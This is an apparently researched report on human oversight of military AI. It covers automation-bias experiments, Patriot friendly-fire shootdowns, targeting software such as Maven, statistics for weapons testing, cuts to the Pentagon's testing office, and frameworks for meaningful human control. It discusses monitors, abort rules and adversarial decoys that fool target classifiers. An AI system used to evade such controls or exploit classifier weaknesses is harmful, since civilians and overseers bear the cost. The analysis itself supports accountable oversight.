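Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, built a simulated drone mission of 12 rounds. In each round, a participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that a mistake could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

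| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the online experiment, people's final answers were less accurate than chance when the robot disagreed with them. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box.

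Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. On average, the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. This mistaken belief gave them good reason to switch, but they had no evidence for it beyond the robot's manner. A trained operator would normally have seen a system perform in exercises, and Holbrook and colleagues state that the task was not meant to model real military targeting. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about drone crews, but crews may well share the willingness to assume that an untested machine is competent.

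*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants looked at a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some were told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still going on.

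Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more easily swayed by its advice. People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers after its advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Telling people that the AI had been thoroughly tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points, even though that information should have mattered most.

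However, these rates include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice in general, not only automation bias. The participants were also barely better than chance at the task, and it makes sense for a person who is guessing to listen to an adviser. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 right, when guessing would have given 2.5.

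### Army cadets

Better evidence came in May 2026, when *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Both groups had taken the aircraft test, and the comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians did so almost equally often for both.

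This is encouraging because it suggests that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues, one of whom works at West Point, think military education probably helped but say they cannot prove it, because the groups differed in other ways. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. They were much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 per cent right during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. Above all, a 12-minute survey does not reproduce the twenty-third hour of a quiet shift. The test also could not detect when people miss a threat because the machine raised no alarm.

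Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as civilians did, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds respectively. This is probably less worrying than it sounds, because many of these "rejections" may come from people who were right the first time and had nothing to change. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of every nine, there would be about 524 easier rounds with advice. The 516 rounds therefore seem to include those in which the AI only confirmed the cadet's first answer.

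Supervisors can also err by trusting the machine too little. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Experienced professionals outside the military may make the same error. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Their performance did improve when they had information about the case that the AI lacked. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had no such information, and a more attentive crew with the same screen might have done no better.

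### When a better machine gives a worse result

Making a machine more accurate can fail to reduce the number of errors that get through if it also makes the supervisor less careful. Suppose that targeting software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A supervisor who catches 60 per cent of the errors stops 12 and lets 8 through. The manufacturer then halves the error rate, which leaves 10 wrong recommendations. But the supervisor now sees mistakes so rarely that he grows complacent and catches only 15 per cent. On average he stops 1.5 errors and lets 8.5 through, slightly more than before the software improved.

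The number of errors that get through is the number of recommendations, multiplied by the error rate, multiplied by the share of errors that the supervisor misses. In the example, the new software does better than the old only if the supervisor still catches more than 20 per cent of the errors. At his best, this supervisor reduced 20 errors to 8, so software that made fewer than 8 errors in 1,000 recommendations would do better even with nobody checking. Complacency can therefore cancel out a modest improvement but not a very large one. This supports the argument for relying on proven reliability, provided that somebody has measured the error rate under realistic conditions.

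Research supports the direction of the effect, but not its size in this example. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident.

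If faster software lets the same staff handle 5,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, the number of missed errors rises from 8 to 40, even if the supervisor is just as careful. A careful supervisor will also reject some good recommendations. If he turned down 5 per cent of the 980 correct ones, he would lose 49 of them to stop 12 errors. That may be acceptable to a planner choosing which buildings to bomb, but a missile-defence crew would fail to fire at some real missiles.

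### Software that only advises

Most military AI that helps with targeting only finds and recommends possible targets, and a person decides whether to attack them. Such software is not an autonomous weapon, but carelessly approving a recommendation can kill as many people as an autonomous weapon can.

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. They also cite press reports that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, where it gave senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

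Those figures measure speed, not how carefully anyone checked the targets. A reviewer who received a hypothetical 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift would have 29 seconds for each, about half of what the Patriot crew had. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, *Military Times*). Their warning is plausible even if the software is accurate, because approval is a real check only if the approver has the time and independent information to say no. But staff who gather the facts in ten minutes instead of ten hours could spend some of the time saved on checking them, if their commanders let them.

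*Military Times* connected the hearing with the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that does not show that AI played any part in the strike. To establish that, investigators would have to find out who or what proposed the target, how old the information was, what the approving officer saw and how long he had to look at it. Without such findings, the strike is a reason to ask about overtrust but not evidence of it, because outdated records or a misread photograph could have led to the same result with no AI involved.

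Israel's use of a program called Lavender in Gaza shows how easily people can blame such failures on the wrong cause. Early reports said that officers had only seconds to approve the people it suggested as targets. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later newspaper investigation, think this was probably wrong and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the decision that mattered was a policy. Operators could have followed it without any automation bias, and paying closer attention would not have corrected an order to accept weak evidence.

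### Training, design and workload

Many specialists reply that automation bias is manageable. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues that organisations can reduce it through training, design and better processes. Its case studies include Army and Navy air defence.

The West Point results are the most hopeful evidence for training, but the Patriot's later history is less encouraging. After 2003 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added incidents like the shootdowns to its courses, and taught operators how to question a classification. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer and that routine postings still moved people on before they became proficient. When tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, the same kinds of incident occurred. He adds that simulators are of limited help because it is hard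 to train for the extreme situations in which human intervention matters most. His account is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias, though training may still reduce it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective interface designs encourage users to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Independent checks take time, so an army that adopts this advice will lose some of the speed for which it bought the software.

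Some of the best remedies for the Tornado accident did not require anyone at the Patriot battery to be more alert. The Ministry of Defence reported recommendations that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado be modified to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. Either measure might have alerted the crew to the fault, allowing them to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

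In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the rest to people. This would reduce a supervisor's workload, but it is riskier with weapons. A mistaken strike cannot be corrected later, as a wrong fact-check can, and the weapon may be confident when it is wrong. The Tornado met all of the Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile, so a filter based on those criteria would not have marked it as doubtful.

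The armed forces can also take the decision away from the crew. After a Patriot shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. They launched no more missiles in that campaign, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley writes that the rule in effect removed the Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts a high degree of automation against large numbers of incoming ballistic missiles, because operators who tried to check every shot could be overwhelmed. He objects that the Army relied on automatic mode in lower, more crowded airspace, where the system was much more likely to mistake one object for another.

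## Can testing show that an autonomous weapon deserves trust?

A very accurate unsupervised weapon can make fewer mistakes than a less accurate one with a careful supervisor. But an army can act on this only if it knows how often the weapon fails. Although testers can measure some failure rates quite well, the failures that matter most in war, such as attacks on bystanders in untested conditions, are rare and hard to reproduce in tests.

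### Verification, validation and two kinds of test

Verification checks that a weapon meets its specification, while validation checks that a weapon built to that specification would do what its users need. The Patriot that shot down the British Tornado might have passed verification, since its computer seems to have applied its criteria for a hostile missile correctly. But those criteria were too broad for Iraq, which was a failure of validation.

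Verification gets harder when a weapon picks its targets with a trained classifier, because nobody can write down what a tank looks like in every light and from every angle. Engineers can still verify the code that keeps the weapon inside a boundary or disarms the warhead on command. They assess the classifier mostly by its score on a set of labelled images, which is useful only to the extent that the images are realistic.

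In developmental testing, engineers run controlled trials to find faults and compare the weapon's performance with its specification. They might establish, for example, that a drone recognises a tank at two kilometres in clear weather. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, often with somebody playing the enemy. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the purpose of operational testing is to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat. Such a test might reveal that tired soldiers sometimes enter the wrong search area.

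Neither kind of test measures restraint unless the testers plan for it. Wood points out that a system that strikes less reliably may be more ethical if it holds fire because of safeguards for civilians. Testers who counted only hits would record each of those decisions as a failure. A test on a range with only ten old tanks also can't show whether the weapon would attack a school bus. Testers therefore have to put buses on the range too, and count strikes on wrong targets separately from missed targets.

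### How many trials are enough?

Suppose that a weapon attacks a wrong target with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually look for the largest *p* that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

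*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* once *n* reaches a few dozen. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Shortcut (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

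Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,750 if the test plan allows one failure. Even that rate may be too high, because an army that launched 10,000 such weapons a year could expect up to ten wrong attacks.

Small tests can be falsely reassuring. A weapon that attacks the wrong target in an average of one trial in 100 still has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a mistake.

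Independent trials are also hard to arrange. Thirty drones with identical software, flying over the same field in the same haze, will tend to succeed or fail together, so they may amount to little more than one trial. Repeating that trial 3,000 times would not show how the drones perform in other conditions.

### When the battlefield differs from the range

The formula assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations in which the army will use the weapon. Suppose 3,000 trials without a failure have shown a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent in range-like conditions. Suppose also that 5 per cent of wartime attacks take place in conditions the testers never tried, and that the weapon is wrong 20 per cent of the time in those conditions. The overall failure rate is then about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the bound. Another 3,000 trials on the same range would not reveal the problem.

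A weapon that passes its tests may still fail in new conditions, and trained classifiers are especially prone to this. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe modern AI's "brittleness", meaning that performance can drop quickly outside the training data, even when a person would consider the change irrelevant. They also warn that engineers who keep adjusting a weapon in one place may fit it too closely to that place. In a hypothetical case, a weapon trained on images from many climates, including the tropics, could do badly there if it was tested and tuned only in temperate Europe. A hurried programme could easily make this mistake. If engineers fix the weapon after every failure and rerun the same course until it passes, the pass may mainly show that they have fitted the weapon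 to the course.

An enemy adds to the problem by choosing the conditions in which the weapon operates. For example, a certain pattern of paint might make the classifier mistake a truck for a tank. If the pattern turned up by chance only once in 10,000 trials, testers would probably never see it. An enemy who discovered it could paint it on trucks to use them as decoys, or on a bus to cause an atrocity. The average failure rate estimated from trials would then be of little use. Operational testers try to allow for this by having their own people attack the weapon, but they can try only the tricks they think of.

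Software updates also weaken the evidence, because the clean trials tested only the earlier version. With conventional code, engineers can often show that a change to one part does not affect another. But if they retrain a classifier to recognise tanks in snow, they change the same numerical weights it uses in the desert, so it may get worse there. Strictly, the count of clean trials then goes back to zero. In practice, testers carry over some of the old evidence because the two versions are similar, but how much to carry over is a matter of judgement.

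### Simulation, limits and retesting

A simulator can run 3,000 engagements overnight, with fog, jamming and refugees, without putting anyone at risk, but the resulting bound applies to the failure rate inside the simulator. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged simulated dogfights in which an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The AI had exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft has to work out from imperfect sensors. Testers can check a simulator by using it to predict the results of live trials, and they can trust it more where the predictions are accurate. Simulation is better for finding failures than for proving there are none. Amy Henninger, now the Pentagon's chief operational tester, seems to take a similar view. According to Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025), she promised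 at her confirmation hearing to press for automation everywhere she could, though not at the expense of live testing.

Another remedy is to confine the weapon to tested conditions. Engineers can add a simple monitor, separate from the classifier, that tracks the weapon's position, altitude, flight time and sensors. If the weapon crosses a limit, the monitor calls off the attack or makes the weapon wait for an operator. Directive 3000.09 requires something similar for limits of time and place. The monitor is much easier to verify than the classifier because its rules are short and exact. In the example above, a monitor that stopped four-fifths of the attacks in untested conditions would reduce the overall failure rate from 1.1 to about 0.3 per cent.

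The monitor can enforce only limits that it can measure. It can use a clock and a navigation receiver (if nobody is jamming it) to detect that the weapon has left the valley. It has no equally simple way to detect that the vehicles in the valley are of a kind missing from the training images, and the classifier may report high confidence in a wrong answer. Calling off an attack can also be dangerous. An attack drone can usually turn away safely, but a ship may be lost if its gun stops when the incoming missile looks unfamiliar.

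After an update, engineers can rerun a large library of old trials, mostly in simulation, to check whether anything has stopped working. This "regression testing" catches many faults cheaply, but it will not catch a new fault in a situation missing from the library. The Department of Defense requires retesting after changes. It also wants testers to confirm that AI weapons can be reprogrammed rapidly, which makes sense when an enemy keeps changing tactics. But an army that retrains its weapons every two weeks does not have time to run 3,000 live trials of each version.

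Monitoring after fielding provides the most realistic evidence because it comes from actual combat, but it arrives late. An army that used 200 munitions a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong attack, would wait five years on average for the first one, and might not notice it. A munition that destroys the wrong vehicle 40 kilometres behind enemy lines also destroys its own camera, and the classifier that chose the target may label the last image a success. Somebody has to compare the results with independent evidence, such as satellite pictures or reports from the ground. In some American projects, officials do not know whether anyone will do any monitoring.

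### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a way to put all this evidence together. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and engineers have long written them for railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft. The writer begins with one claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. For a loitering munition, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to hunt armoured vehicles in a particular valley for up to 30 minutes. The smaller claims might include:

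- The classifier mistakes other vehicles for tanks less often than a stated rate, on images typical of that valley and season.
- The munition cannot leave the valley, or it disarms itself if it does.
- An enemy with known jamming equipment cannot defeat the boundary.
- Operators enter the right coordinates, and the software warns them if they don't.
- No civilians or friendly troops are in the valley during the attack.

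Each claim needs a different kind of evidence: live trials for the first, code verification for the second, and exercises with soldiers for the fourth. The last claim depends on intelligence gathered that day, not on the munition, so the case would have to name who checks that intelligence and how old it may be. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest claim instead of arguing over whether the weapon is "reliable".

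A well-formatted assurance case can still make a bad argument. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) called a lamentable job that had missed the key dangers. The people who wrote the safety case had already assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the exercise largely as paperwork. Anyone writing a case for a weapon that an army has already decided to buy will be strongly tempted to do the same.

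### Measuring pilots' trust

Tests of the machine can show how far it deserves trust, but researchers have to test its users to find out how far they trust it. DARPA tried to do both in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that began in 2019 and included the simulated dogfights. Its designers wanted software to fly the aircraft in close combat while the pilot managed the wider battle. A pilot would do this only if he was willing to stop watching the software.

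DARPA reported in 2021 that the researchers had fitted an L-29 jet trainer with sensors to record the physiological responses of a pilot in the rear seat. The pilot did battle-management tasks on a screen while the aircraft manoeuvred. A safety pilot in front carried out the software's control commands, so the AI seemed to the rear pilot to be flying. The researchers could compare how much time the rear pilot spent on the tasks with how often he looked out of the window to check on the aircraft.

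A pilot's behavior is better evidence of trust than a questionnaire, because a pilot who claims to trust the software but keeps looking out of the window plainly has doubts. But a pilot who stops checking may be either justifiably confident or complacent, and the two look the same from outside. To tell them apart, researchers need to vary how well the software performs and see whether the pilot's checking changes with it. DARPA's public announcements have focused much more on the flying than on any such results.

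ACE then put AI in control of a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Between December 2022 and September 2023 the team made 21 test flights, which led to practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. But even 21 flights without a failure, all with the same software, could not rule out a failure rate as high as 13 per cent per flight, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code during the testing.

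In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A for about an hour. The Associated Press reported that he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. One flight without a failure is, on its own, compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent, though Kendall also knew about the rest of the programme. A practice dogfight with one known opponent does not test whether the software can tell an enemy from a bystander.

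### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Someone other than the weapon's buyers has to judge whether such tests are good enough. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) does this, and the director's office reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. Directive 3000.09 also gives the office a role in setting test standards for autonomous weapons.

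Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office on 27 May 2025. He justified them in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and projected savings of more than $300 million a year. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week.

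The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), whose appendix lists 89 authorised civilian positions before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. Other accounts of the same audit put the starting figure at 126. The audit found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in areas they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

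The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Staff cuts do not explain all of the drop, since Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing and that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. For autonomous weapons, the gaps that staff described in electronic warfare expertise matter more, because jamming is a main reason for wanting such weapons. So does the office's limited oversight of fast-track purchasing, since new drones seem likely to be bought this way. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on one fast-track route, which its staff feared the armed services might use to avoid required tests.

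Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 that the cuts endangered troops and taxpayers' money, and that the Pentagon had still produced no analysis to justify them (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Hegseth argues more broadly that slow purchasing is dangerous too. In November 2025 he said: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A soldier who needs a drone today may well be safer with an imperfect one than with none. But the trade is easier to defend if someone measures the risk the Pentagon is accepting, and the auditors found less capacity to do that. They did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts.

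The office again has a Senate-confirmed director, Henninger. According to DOT&E, she took her oath on 23 March 2026, a week after the office sent its latest annual report to Congress. In June the office was still analysing whether its staff matched its workload. Congress has passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job.

By the end of July the office had also taken its unclassified annual reports, some of them public for years, off its open website. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This concern is partly reasonable for autonomous weapons, because an enemy who read that a classifier fails in snow could wait for snow. But the office could already put such details in a classified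 version, and Warren and Norcross cite a law that requires an unclassified one alongside it. Without the public reports, allies and voters can check less of a weapon's record for themselves. POGO has posted copies of the reports that were removed.

### Testing in place of a supervisor

Defenders of human control can argue that even a supervisor who is far from perfect greatly reduces the amount of testing an army needs. If a commander wants fewer than one wrong attack in 1,000, testing the weapon alone takes about 3,000 error-free trials. With a supervisor, 300 error-free trials of the weapon would put its error rate below 1 per cent. If the supervisor then catches 29 out of 29 mistakes in a separate test, his miss rate is below 10 per cent. Together, the two results put the rate of wrong attacks below 1 in 1,000 after 329 trials, although confidence in the combined figure is lower, at 90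 per cent or more, because either bound could be wrong.

A human supervisor can reduce the amount of testing a weapon needs only if he is as alert in war as he was in the exercise, when he knew that the testers would show him mistakes. He also needs a source of information separate from the weapon, which the Patriot crew in Kuwait lacked. An army that relies on a supervisor therefore has to test him as well, on long, dull shifts and with the screens he will use in war. Those tests may be harder to arrange than another thousand test flights.

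Advocates of testing often ask only that the weapon do at least as well as the people or weapons it replaces. This standard is fair, but checking it takes many trials. If human-directed attacks hit a wrong target 1 per cent of the time and the machine does so 0.5 per cent of the time, testers need about 4,700 trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Wartime records cannot easily replace these trials, because armies often do not know how many of their own attacks went wrong.

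Testing can most plausibly replace a person's consent to each shot for a weapon like a ship's gun that defends against missiles over open sea. Few kinds of object fly at a ship as fast as a missile, and the navy can test the gun against realistic targets year after year, keep its software stable, and switch it off near civilian air routes. Hardly any of this is true of a munition that hunts vehicles near a town with a classifier its makers retrain every month. A munition confined to a small valley for half an hour falls between the two. Its makers may be able to prove that it stays in the valley and recognises tanks, but no trial on a range can show that the valley will be free of civilians on the day of the attack.

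## What forms of human oversight have been proposed?

Even a well-tested munition can encounter a bus beside the tank it was sent to attack, so somebody has to decide whether an attack there is acceptable. Proposals for human oversight differ on when that person decides, what they know at the time, and what the weapon does if they don't respond.

### Four arrangements

One form of oversight requires an operator to approve each attack. For example, a munition sent to hunt enemy tanks in a valley finds a vehicle, transmits a picture and waits. The operator compares the picture with whatever else he knows about the valley, then approves or rejects the attack. If he doesn't answer, there is no attack. Anduril's chief executive described this practice for the Altius drone. It fails if the picture omits something important, such as a family sheltering behind the vehicle, or if the operator approves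 whatever the system recommends, as people in experiments on automation bias often did. It also stops working if the enemy jams the link.

Under supervision with a veto, the operator sees the same picture, but the munition attacks after, say, ten seconds unless he stops it. In that time he has to notice the picture, understand it, decide, and get a command to the munition. If each step takes three seconds, he is two seconds too late. If he isn't paying attention, the munition may hit a bus, whereas if his approval were required, his inattention would let a tank escape. If the link fails, he can't stop the attack, and it goes ahead unless the designers have provided for that.

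With advance authorisation, the commander sets a target type, an area and a time limit before launch, such as tanks in a particular valley for the next 30 minutes. The commander relies on intelligence about who is in the valley and on knowledge of the mistakes the munition makes. Nobody has to watch the munition after launch. The arrangement fails if the limits are too loose or the situation changes after launch. In an example from Just Security, drones sent to attack a scattered tank formation arrive 20 minutes after the sighting. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could by then be 10 kilometres away, so a circle certain to contain it would cover about 314 square kilometres. A commander who authorises attacks throughout that circle can hardly know what else is in it.

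Under a required abort, the designers or the commander decide beforehand that the munition will break off, fly home or disarm itself if it receives no signal for a set time, such as five seconds. When this rule is combined with a veto, a broken link prevents the attack instead of permitting it. But an enemy with a jammer can then make every munition abort, and may be able to follow one that flies home back to the people who launched it. The time limit is also a compromise, because a short one lets brief interruptions end missions needlessly, while a long one gives the munition time to attack when nobody can stop it.

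| Arrangement | Speed | Need for communications | When human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Slowest, because every attack waits for a person | A working link at the moment of decision | After the weapon finds a target and before it attacks |
| Supervision with a veto | Machine speed, plus any delay built in for the operator | A working link for the veto, though not for the attack | At activation, and again if the operator intervenes |
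| Advance authorisation | Machine speed | None after launch | Before launch |
| Abort or return on lost contact | Depends on the arrangement it accompanies | A regular signal, whose loss ends the mission | When somebody writes the rule |

Armies can combine these arrangements. A commander might authorise attacks on tanks in an empty part of the valley, require approval for each attack near the road, and set the munition to return if it loses contact there.

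### Meaningful human control

In March 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, however, British military doctrine had stated that an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor was "only a small technical step" from one that fires based on its own sensors. Under the doctrine, this would be legal if the software properly applied the law of war and the rules of engagement.

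Article 36's *Killer Robots*, a paper published in 2013 by a British campaign group, argued that the minister's promise meant little until the government defined control. Somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so on a loose definition every weapon is under human control. The group called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements:

- **Information:** the operator and planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
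- **Action:** a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The requirement for action seems to rule out an attack that goes ahead only because nobody vetoed it. Its effect on advance authorisation is less clear, since launching a munition is also a positive step. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but thought control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed fresh consideration. It also set out the usual defence of ships' anti-missile guns, that the operator understands what the sensor responds to and controls where and for how long the weapon operates. The group complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits. Article 36 (2015) later added that control has to be more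 than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" became widely used, but was often shortened to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that the shorter phrase could refer to control over the weapon system, its critical functions or individual attacks. A commander who can switch a munition on and off controls the weapon in one sense, even if he has never considered any of its attacks.

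Later definitions tend to share four elements, which Hepworth and colleagues take from two earlier reviews: training and clear information for the operator, a way to intervene and enough time to do so, thorough testing, and accountability throughout the weapon's life. Strictly applied, the second element would exclude the radar-homing missile, which nobody can stop after launch. The UN expert group on these weapons has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which accommodates such weapons more easily.

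### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without a theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply one from the philosophy of free will. They began with John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia who sees an injured stranger in the street may know that he ought to help yet be unable to go outside, so his behaviour does not respond to a reason he accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful control.

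Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one condition for meaningful human control "tracking". The whole system, including its operators, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose a commander would not attack if children were near the target. The system must then be able to detect children and hold fire, even if none happen to be there during the actual attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the difficulty with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so a husky in the snow would have fooled it.

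The tracing condition requires at least one person who helped to design or use the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can go wrong even if everyone means well. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it, while the commanders accept responsibility for using it but overestimate what it can do. Because no one both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, no one is well placed to prevent a mistake.

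The shooting down of the British Tornado in 2003 shows how the two conditions differ from simply requiring human approval. The Patriot crew approved the attack, but the tracking condition was not met. The crew wanted to destroy missiles and spare friendly aircraft, while the system classified targets by features that the descending Tornado shared with a missile, so it labelled the Tornado as one. The electronic identification challenge did not correct the mistake.

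Tracing probably failed too, although this is harder to establish. The crew could expect to answer for the decision, but they had not been trained to recognise false alarms. Whoever set the broad criteria may have known how much the criteria covered, but did not decide whether to fire over Kuwait. Unless some other officer understood both the fault and his own responsibility for it, nobody met the tracing condition. Narrower criteria and better training would have helped with both conditions, but having a second officer approve the launch from the same screen might have changed nothing.

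Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory takes a middle position in an older dispute. Some critics of autonomous weapons, among them the philosopher Peter Asaro, hold that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda replies that NATO's targeting procedures can keep a weapon under control without such a decision, because commanders who follow them will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person to be close to the attack in space or time, but they doubt that commanders know enough for the procedures to work. A general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can operate lawfully in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether an enemy could take it over.

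An attack can meet both conditions for meaningful human control and still be wrong. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack, the weapon responds to his reasons and he understands what he is doing, so the attack is under meaningful human control and he is guilty of it. The theory also does not specify whose reasons should count or how reliably a weapon must respond to them, so it gives engineers no figure for how often the munition must detect the children.

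### Humans as handlers

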